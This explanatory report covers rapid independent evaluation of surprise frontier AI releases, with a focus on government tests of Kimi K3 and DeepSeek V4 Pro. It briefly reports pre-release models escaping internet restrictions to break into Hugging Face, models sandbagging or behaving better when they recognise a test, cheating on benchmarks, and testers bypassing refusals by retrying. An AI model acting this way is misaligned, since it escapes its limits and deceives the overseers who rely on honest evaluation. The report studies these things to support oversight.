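# Rapid independent evaluation of a surprise frontier AI model release

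## What is a surprise release, and what would evaluators need to find out?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Outside organisations can usually test such a model shortly before its public release. A surprise release is one where they could not do so, or where the model is much more capable than they expected. They then have days to work out what the model can do and how much harm it could cause, because people with bad intentions may already be using it.

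The independent evaluators that attempt this are government institutes, non-profits and firms outside the model's developer. The best-known government bodies are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Among the non-profits, METR has done much of the work on how models behave when they act on their own.

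### How a model reaches the public

A developer first trains the model, saving versions known as checkpoints along the way. The company's own staff and automated agents often then use the model for research, coding and operations. The developer may next give limited access to a few chosen customers or testers before it opens a public service, either an app or an API (which lets other people's software send requests to the model). Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service. The developer of an open-weight model also publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Developers don't have to go through every stage.

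Outside testing has tended to come late in this sequence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical outside evaluation as a test of checkpoints through an API before deployment. Often this was the final checkpoint, shortly before release (Apollo Research, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). Evaluators need an agreement with the developer to test before release. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). The three most recent, from May 2026, cover testing before and after release, and the developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*).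 Evaluators without an agreement have to wait until the model is publicly available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments at the start of 2026 relied on public information and public products.

Testing a model only at the end of development misses what happens earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were not yet available to the public got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating, but Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model. To catch what late testing misses, Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine the whole training run, including intermediate checkpoints and the reward signals. Until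 that is normal, a company may use a model internally for a long time before any outsider begins to evaluate it.

A release can also extend beyond its launch date, and a model that evaluators first found unremarkable could in principle surprise them months later. UK AISI has suggested repeating tests when a developer adds tools, a longer context window or a fine-tuning service, and when third parties publish something that draws new abilities out of existing models, such as better agent software.

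### Three kinds of surprise

Developers can release a model without notice. UK AISI, for instance, planned to test the open-weight model Kimi K3 only once its developer had published the weights. Evaluators in this position may have good tests but too little time, so they need staff who can drop other work, test software that runs on an unfamiliar model, and computing power they have already reserved. Very short notice has much the same effect. Some testers said they were getting days instead of the weeks they once had, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and researchers often work through one rate-limited connection shared with other testers.

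A model can also be more capable than anyone expected, even when evaluators know the developer and the release date. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing. If a model completes nearly every task in a test, the result gives only a lower limit on its ability. Evaluators therefore need much harder tests than current models call for, not just spare staff. These tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular cybersecurity benchmark would require unpublished software vulnerabilities. A single vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are also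 bidding for them.

The remaining case is a developer that evaluators do not know or that will not cooperate. Suppose a company with no government agreement opens a paid service for a model near the frontier, publishes almost nothing about it, and closes any account that sends suspicious-looking requests. Spare staff and harder tests would not be much use if the company could shut evaluators out. Evaluators would also have no version of the model without safeguards and no contact at the company. Preparing for this case largely means finding lawful ways to buy access and protecting the people who test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Even friendly developers give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", the former METR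 researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios.

One release could combine all three, and a plan that covers only the lack of notice would then fail twice over.

### The questions an assessment must answer

Developers already have a rough list of what to look for. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among its member companies, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, autonomous AI research and, for some developers, deception. After a surprise release, evaluators must also test the safeguards, because no outsider has done so yet.

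1. How much of a cyber attack can the model carry out? UK AISI sets short tasks on single skills, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), at four levels from novice to expert. It also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model must attempt a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model can do well on the short tasks and still lose its way in a range.

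2. Could the model help someone make a biological or chemical weapon? Benchmarks of scientific knowledge run quickly but are weak evidence. It is more telling to know whether the model removes a bottleneck, meaning something that now stops most people who might try. Laboratory skill is the usual example.

3. How much can the model do without supervision? Software engineering tasks give a first indication. The larger concern is a model that can carry out AI research by itself.

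4. Do the safeguards hold? Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as refusals, filters and account bans. Evaluators want two measurements: what the model can do with safeguards removed, and how hard it is to get past them when they are in place.

5. Does the model behave deceptively? It may underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. It may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research warns that a model capable of both deception and this kind of recognition could look benign in evaluation and act differently afterwards.

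6. What could an attacker do with this model that was out of reach before?

The last question needs a comparison. In the most direct version, researchers ask novices to work through a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how many succeed. The difference is the uplift:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose 10% of novices succeed with ordinary tools and 25% succeed with the new model, an uplift of 15 percentage points. If 22% already succeed with an older model that anyone can download, the new one adds only three points to what an attacker could already achieve. A large uplift figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluators say which tools the comparison group could use.

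Studies with human participants take time, so the Frontier Model Forum describes a faster method, which is to compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the developer judged safe enough to release. If the new model is weaker, it probably adds little risk. If it is about as strong, the argument holds only when the new model will have similar safeguards. This method works well for clearing unremarkable models but badly for a surprise release, because a model stronger than all earlier ones has no comparable predecessor that was judged safe, and one with downloadable weights cannot keep the safeguards that made its predecessor acceptable.

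### Capability and risk

Capability is what a model can do under test, while risk is the chance and size of harm once particular people have the model and others are defending themselves. High capability does not always mean high risk. UK AISI's cyber ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model completing one is good evidence that it could attack a poorly defended network, but much weaker evidence that it could attack a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

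Much of the risk lies outside the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that it emerges from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices together, and that a model can do harm without reaching outside users, as the Hugging Face break-in later showed. Price also matters, because an attacker who can afford more attempts does not need each one to succeed. A long run on a UK AISI range cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that did not get as far.

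Evaluators can measure some capabilities in a few days, but any statement about risk also rests on assumptions about attackers and defenders, which evaluators should state. A high score can therefore overstate the danger, and a low score can understate it if the testers failed to draw out what the model can do (elicitation).

### What makes an evaluator independent

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or infrastructure provider. They add that evaluators must be able to run the tests, repeat them and continue testing over time. In practice, disputes about independence concern access, money and freedom to publish.

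The main reference point for access is AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. It requires at least that evaluators can make open-ended queries to the model, have adequate computing power and time, and control the scope and methods of the evaluation. Taking part in a test does not guarantee any of this. In a 2025 joint exercise between national institutes, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running the models.

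The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would rule out evaluators that a frontier developer owns or governs, that do other significant business with one, or whose payment depends on their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Donations are less clear-cut. In 2025 the non-profit Transluce received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted gifts, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Disclosing such gifts lets readers judge for themselves but doesn't remove the evaluator's dependence on them.

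Personal ties are harder to police in such a small field. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to a researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said that it takes no money from frontier developers and that the appointment came after the investigation had ended. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's employment check covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It would miss a job that ended last month or a pending job offer. This criticism seems fair and easy to address, since scientific journals routinely ask about the previous few years. Companies and safety officials reply that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging these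 models. That can be true even if the criticism is fair, and the pool of qualified people will look even smaller in an emergency.

Government institutes avoid most of the commercial pressure, but they answer to politicians. MeriTalk reported that CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

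An evaluator with good access can still lose its independence if it isn't free to publish. Brundage and colleagues write that when an assessment uses non-public information, developers can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether it appears at all. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow a company only a time-limited right to redact, for reasons such as security, privacy and trade secrets. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that evaluators be allowed to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot secure a pass by withholding information. After three days with an unfamiliar model, evaluators may well have insufficient evidence to answer several of the six questions.

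### Why speed matters more once weights can be downloaded

Open weights remove one obstacle to independent evaluation, because anyone with enough hardware can test the model without the developer's permission. They also allow private hosting and kinds of safety research that aren't possible with a closed model, but they change what findings can be used for.

If evaluators discover in the third week after release that a closed model is dangerous, the developer can still tighten its filters, ban users or withdraw the model. UK AISI explains that the developer permanently loses those options once the weights are public. Copies run on private machines that nobody monitors, and users can often easily undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Evaluators can therefore influence the decision to publish the weights only if they report their findings beforehand.

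Evaluating an open-weight model quickly still matters after its release, even though nobody can recall it, because attackers can start using it on the first day and defenders still have work to do. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to secure their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In its tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

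Those figures cover only cyber capability, and UK AISI says they do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. If an open-weight model made such a jump without warning and matched the best closed models on release, defenders would have no time to prepare. How soon they learned what it could do would depend largely on how fast someone could test it.

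## What have outside evaluators managed in the first days after a release?

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, opened its Kimi K3 model to customers on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on the day of the release that the model's benchmark scores had surprised much of the industry. Without the weights, outside developers could use K3 but could not inspect it or run it on their own machines.

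On 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before the weights were due, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It is a useful case because the two institutes reported their raw results and acknowledged that they had run only some of their tests.

### How the two institutes tested Kimi K3

One test used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how well models write exploits, programs that use a software flaw to carry out an attack. Each of its 41 tasks is built on a recent flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it does not have to discover the flaw itself. It must then build the most powerful exploit it can.

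The scoring gives credit for partial progress. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which used the same benchmark, the 16 possible markers range from crashing the program, through reading and writing its memory at will, to arbitrary code execution (running any code on the target). A model's score is the share of available markers it reaches across all the tasks, so it can score fairly well without completing an attack.

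The other test was UK AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones". K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
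| Complete solves of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | none reported | up to 7 of 10 |

K3 was better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in that area as of June 2026, but much worse than the leading US models. The institutes did not name the US models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that their average ExploitBench score was 76.2%.

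The gap is smaller when K3 is compared with some models that were already publicly available. In its GLM-5.2 report from the same month, CAISI gave ExploitBench scores of 57% for Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. K3's 32% is less than half the score of the unnamed leaders, but only about six to nine points below GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The comparison is rough, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one report and 24% in the other. Still, a reader who saw only the phrase "significantly below" could easily overestimate how far K3 trailed the publicly available models.

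K3's failure to reach full code execution is harder to dismiss. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may be responsible, but neither institute tested this hypothesis.

K3's average on the range includes one complete solve, so its other nine attempts must have ended at around step 15 on average. The later steps also take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A model that completes half the steps has therefore done less than half the work.

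The single solve was still important because anyone would soon be able to download K3. UK AISI and CAISI had previously seen four publicly released models complete the range, all of them closed. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

K3 attempted all of this work with its safeguards unchanged. The institutes had switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models so that refusals would not lower those models' scores.

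### What the institutes left out

UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, but based their estimates for other models on more tasks and more kinds of skill. K3's estimate also has a wider margin of error. The published results cover only cyber. Of the six questions an assessment should answer, the joint test addressed the first, part of the fourth (whether safeguards hold) and, by comparing K3 with GLM-5.2, a little of the sixth (what an attacker gains).

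The institutes did not explain the hosting problem, but CAISI's normal practice helps explain it. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own rented servers, sending no queries to the developer's service or to other companies hosting the model. It then reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. None of this is possible until a model's weights are available.

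Scarce computing capacity may also have kept the list of tests short. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, because demand had exceeded its computing power. Evaluators may also have been reluctant to send private test material to servers that the developer controls.

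The GLM-5.2 report gives an idea of what a fuller assessment of Kimi K3 would have added. For that report, CAISI also tested mathematics, science and software engineering, and tried to hijack the model by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. It tested safeguards on 30 plainly malicious hacking requests and a set of sensitive biological questions. The results would have been hard to guess from a capability test. GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious hacking requests but refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models did. The Kimi K3 assessment did not show whether K3 had the same weakness in biology.

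### Other outsiders in the first two weeks

Moonshot AI's own benchmark scores were the main evidence on the first day, and the models had not all been tested under identical conditions. According to the *Kimi K3* model card, Moonshot ran K3 in its own agent software, Kimi Code, for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. For rival models, it used the best score available from several other setups, some of which outside testers had run. This is common practice, and using a rival's best score is fairer than using its worst, but differences between models' scores may then come partly from the software around them. Axios warned on release day that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 did real work.

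Within days, experienced readers were discounting K3's benchmark scores. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, thought the model's uneven performance looked like the result of tuning it to well-known benchmarks (Clark, in *Import AI 465*). Before the weights were out, the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind the best closed models, and more probably six. He also noted that Moonshot had run every benchmark at maximum effort, which typically means using far more tokens than rival models do in similar tests. Both writers' judgements now look reasonable, and thezvi's estimate of the lag is close to what government testers have found for open-weight models generally. But both were informed readings of the available evidence, and neither writer ran anything like the institutes' attack simulation.

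Anzen Research, a little-known group, later audited some of what the governments had skipped, including K3's honesty, its refusals and whether it recognised that it was being tested. The group reported that the hosting company's filter, the model's reasoning channel and the wording of a scenario could each change its estimates several-fold. If that is right, a single figure for K3's honesty would mean little. The audit is undated and came after Moonshot had published the weights, so it may fall outside the first two weeks.

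Outsiders can be faster still when they already have a test and only need to run it on the new model. In *Pentest Tests*, the security tester raesene (2026) keeps a set of exercises that give an AI agent 15 minutes to steal a secret key from a badly configured group of servers. He added DeepSeek V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, a week before CAISI published anything on it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general benchmark scores ready when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, on 23 October. Same-day results help to show whether a model deserves attention, but they are much less useful for judging what an attacker could do with it.

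### After the weights came out

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July as planned, which removed the obstacle to fuller testing. UK AISI had planned to then give K3 the same test it gave GLM-5.2, which covered AISI's cyber ranges and 70 of its short tasks, 8 of them at expert level. The test allowed five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

As of 25 November 2026, four months later, UK AISI's list of publications included no such test of K3, only the joint assessment of 23 July. The institutes updated that assessment on 12 August, after the weights were out, but still called the results preliminary and still based the overall estimate on ExploitBench. They may have done more without publishing it, but on the public record, fuller testing has neither confirmed nor changed the first finding.

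The first result may have been a little low. UK AISI said the setup for its July tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it had made no special effort to draw out their full ability. In separate work, it reported that raising the limit on computing power changes the capability it measures. K3 worked under the standard limit of 100 million tokens in the range and might have got further in longer runs.

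The next published government test was of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 whose weights Moonshot planned to release on 4 November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, describes three new ranges with stronger security measures than earlier ones. K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and neither model completed the hardest range. UK AISI judged that the lag between open and closed models was broadly unchanged.

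This can't settle whether the July figures for K3 were too low, because both the model and the ranges are different, but it does show how quickly such a finding goes out of date. In July K3 was well behind the leading closed models, and Moonshot was due to publish weights by early November for a version that matched the best closed models of June. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which comes from outside government, points to a similar lag. It puts GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

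### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the developer's own scores

CAISI had worked just as quickly in the spring, and more broadly. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, and it probably came out on 24 April, when raesene added it to his log, or shortly before. Because CAISI could download the model, it ran the tests on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. As a check, it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

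The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were kept private so that models could not have trained on the answers. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting a program in a different programming language. The other was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

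CAISI combined the results into a single capability estimate and concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek had reported results level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
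| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber, built by CAISI) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software, held-out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (puzzles, held-out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro is within five points of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on the first three benchmarks, but 14 to 17 points behind on the last three. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made the model look weak. The pattern is consistent with the developer having tuned the model to familiar tests, but the less familiar tests may instead require skills that V4 Pro lacks.

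Much the same happened with GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. After a surprise release, the developer's numbers will usually be available first, and these two cases suggest treating them as optimistic.

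The V4 Pro evaluation was broad but gave little direct evidence of how dangerous the model was. It included no cyber range and no test of safeguards. Only one of its nine benchmarks concerned cyber attacks, and CAISI estimated the score on that one from a subset of the tasks. The science benchmarks measured knowledge and reasoning, which falls well short of showing that a model could help somebody make a weapon. For Kimi K3, the institutes instead published a narrow set of results on the risk that worried them most.

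V4 Pro is also a rare case where another institute later tested the same model in more depth. In July, UK AISI found it comparable on short cyber tasks to Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4 Pro. In The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 Pro and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4 Pro sometimes refused, mainly on reverse-engineering tasks, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. By these results, CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag was about right for long attacks but too long for short ones. Anyone who applied that estimate to cyber ability in general would have expected more time to prepare than there was.

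### Has the delay shrunk?

Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. The first five rows below match that count, and the sixth covers UK AISI's December test.

| Model | Release | Published findings | Delay | What the findings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | about 8 months | 19 benchmarks, together with two later DeepSeek models |
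| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | 8 benchmarks in 4 domains, censorship, downloads |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | by 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | at least 7 days | 9 benchmarks in 5 domains, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | dated 8 July 2026 | 22 days, or at least 31 | 9 benchmarks in 4 domains, hijacking, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | 1 cyber benchmark, 1 cyber range |
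| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 8 December 2026 | 46 days | new cyber ranges |

The eight-month delay for R1 overstates how long testing took, because CAISI waited to assess three DeepSeek models together. According to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models did significantly worse than leading US models. Just Security adds that one of them complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, which would have been useful to know in February. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 8 July but quoted Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the published version must have appeared at least 31 days after the model's release.

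The Kimi K2 Thinking report shows what evaluators can do in a month. Besides running eight capability benchmarks, CAISI tested censorship in four languages and found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, against 7% in English. It also counted downloads a month after release and found only a tenth as many as R1 had at the same point. Adoption affects risk, and benchmarks don't measure it. On cyber tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 on CVE-Bench against DeepSeek V3.1's 36.7, but both scored 40.0 on Cybench. CAISI called the improvement modest overall.

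Governments can now publish some results within a week of a release, which they did not do in 2025, though none of the six evaluations took less than a week. Of the two published in a week, the one for V4 Pro omitted most of the tests relevant to misuse, and the one for K3 covered only cyber. When CAISI added tests of safeguards and hijacking for GLM-5.2, it needed at least three weeks. UK AISI's test of K3.1 Pro on harder ranges appeared nearly seven weeks after release and about five weeks after the weights were due. Much of the variation seems to come from how much the institutes chose to test and whether they could run the model themselves. The delay has not fallen steadily, and there are too few cases to infer a trend from the dates.

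### Closed models without open testing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations and launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. UK AISI was able to test the model, and in May it reported on a newer checkpoint. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this checkpoint completed one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The checkpoint did better than earlier versions only a month after the announcement, so even evaluators with access were testing a model that was still changing.

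Most outsiders had to judge Mythos Preview from what others published. Sceptics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 had launched without causing a catastrophe despite matching Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered all the public evidence its researchers could find. They concluded that Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

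In the scores CAISI published in July, the size of the jump also depended on the task. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench, where the model is given the flaw. On CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hacking puzzles, it trailed slightly, 66% to 71%. Epoch AI's review was careful, but it took about two months to appear and could use only the evidence others had chosen to release.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. The system card, OpenAI's account of its safety tests, covered only Thinking, and it was unclear what Pro was. A small group of outside researchers publicly described Pro as a leading model released without any published safety evaluation. They corrected the claim after readers pointed them to earlier OpenAI documents. Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra computation when it answers, and OpenAI had handled earlier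 Pro versions the same way.

OpenAI reasoned that tests of the underlying model are a good guide to the Pro version. That is sensible up to a point, but for GPT-5 the company also ran biological tests on the Pro version, because extra computation can raise scores and the model was already close to OpenAI's threshold for high risk. It is unknown whether OpenAI did the same privately for GPT-5.4 Pro. The correction therefore rules out the idea that OpenAI released a wholly untested model, but it doesn't establish how much more dangerous the Pro version might be than the underlying model.

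The researchers had found the issue some time earlier, when they mistakenly ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and spent $6,000 before they noticed how high the scores were.

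## How long does a full evaluation take, and what can be prepared in advance?

A full evaluation usually takes several weeks. UK AISI and CAISI did only part of that work in the week between Kimi K3's launch and their joint report. Evaluators can do much of the work before they have the model, and the more they prepare, the more they can learn in the first days after a surprise release.

### The steps of an evaluation

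The table divides each step into work that evaluators can do before the model exists and work that has to wait. The early steps broadly follow NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network that includes the UK and US AI institutes.

| Step | What evaluators can prepare | What has to wait for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the questions | Risks to cover, comparison models, possible findings | Questions about the developer's own claims |
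| Get access | Contracts, accounts, security arrangements | The connection, any version without safeguards |
| Connect the test software | Agent software, practice runs on older models | Settings and bug fixes for this model |
| Run automated tests | Test banks, graders, scores of earlier models | The runs themselves |
| Read transcripts | Search tools, trained readers | The reading |
| Improve elicitation | Methods, separate practice tasks | Prompts, tools and further training for this model |
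| Run expert or human studies | Study design, recruitment | Sessions with the model |
| Write up and review | Report template, reviewers | Results, corrections, any review by the developer |

Evaluators can settle most questions before testing starts. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) explains that the institute writes, reviews and approves its experiments before it connects a new model. Staff also draft the report, including the kinds of headline finding they expect, and leave only the final prompts and settings open. This saves time and makes it harder to choose a convenient interpretation once the scores are in. But a draft written for ordinary models may not suit a surprising one, and AISI has listed how flexible report templates should be as an open question.

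Access and test software depend more on the developer. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received two versions of the model, its raw reasoning and a setup guide for Codex, OpenAI's agent software. If the developer doesn't cooperate, evaluators get no such guide and have to find workable settings by trial and error. With tests written in a common framework, such as UK AISI's open-source Inspect, they at least don't have to rebuild everything for each model. When the developer does cooperate, standard terms and a single contact person would reduce the time spent negotiating, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

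Automated tests are comparatively quick to run. UK AISI estimated that they take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Building the tests takes longer, but evaluators can do that before a model is released. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues simulated an AI company in which the model works as a research assistant and has chances to sabotage safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). They used the method on four models, and testing a fifth would need much less design work.

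Many automated tests use another AI model as the grader. NAAIMES recommends checking the grader against human judgement on a sample of answers. Evaluators can do this in advance with older models' answers, although the grader may still misjudge answers from a much stronger model.

Transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, are easy to neglect when time is short, but they can show that a model reached the right answer by cheating. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Anthropic lowered three of its benchmark scores, on 17 February and 6 March, because better detection had found cheating that the first check missed. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that no correction exceeded a quarter of a percentage point, but the company was still finding such cases a month after release, despite having full access to its own model.

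Elicitation also has to wait until evaluators have the model, because the best prompts and tools differ between models. UK AISI tries different prompts, settings and agent software, trains the model further on relevant tasks, and looks for ways around the model's safeguards. Evaluators need separate tasks for this tuning and for the final test, because scores on the tasks they tuned for will be too high.

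Further training can be the hardest part of an evaluation for outsiders to do. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models towards harmful abilities to estimate the worst that an attacker could achieve. Outside experts spent several weeks reviewing the method and results, but they did not repeat the experiment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations apart from the major AI developers have the infrastructure and expertise to do so. After a surprise release there may be no such experiment to review, so evaluators who want to estimate the worst case would need their own training setup.

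Studies with people take longest. UK AISI allowed one to two weeks for tests with some manual work and expert probing, and several weeks for full expert red-teaming (a determined attempt to draw out harmful behaviour) or a human uplift study. If the early results are worrying enough to justify every stage, the whole evaluation takes at least about a month.

Review before publication can add further delay. OpenAI requires outside testers to submit their findings for approval, and its communications and legal team reviewed METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's published contract excerpts exempt non-commercial research on generally available versions from this requirement. Evaluators who first get access to a model on release day may therefore be able to publish sooner than those who tested it before release.

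### What SecureBio did in eight days

The biosecurity group SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran four question-and-answer tests, a set of 542 prompts that measures whether a model refuses the right requests, and two sets of tasks in which the model works as an agent. Three specialists also spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model.

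SecureBio could interpret GPT-5.5's question-and-answer results immediately because it already had scores for human experts and many earlier models. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. SecureBio reported that it outscored every other model they had tested and every expert who had taken the test.

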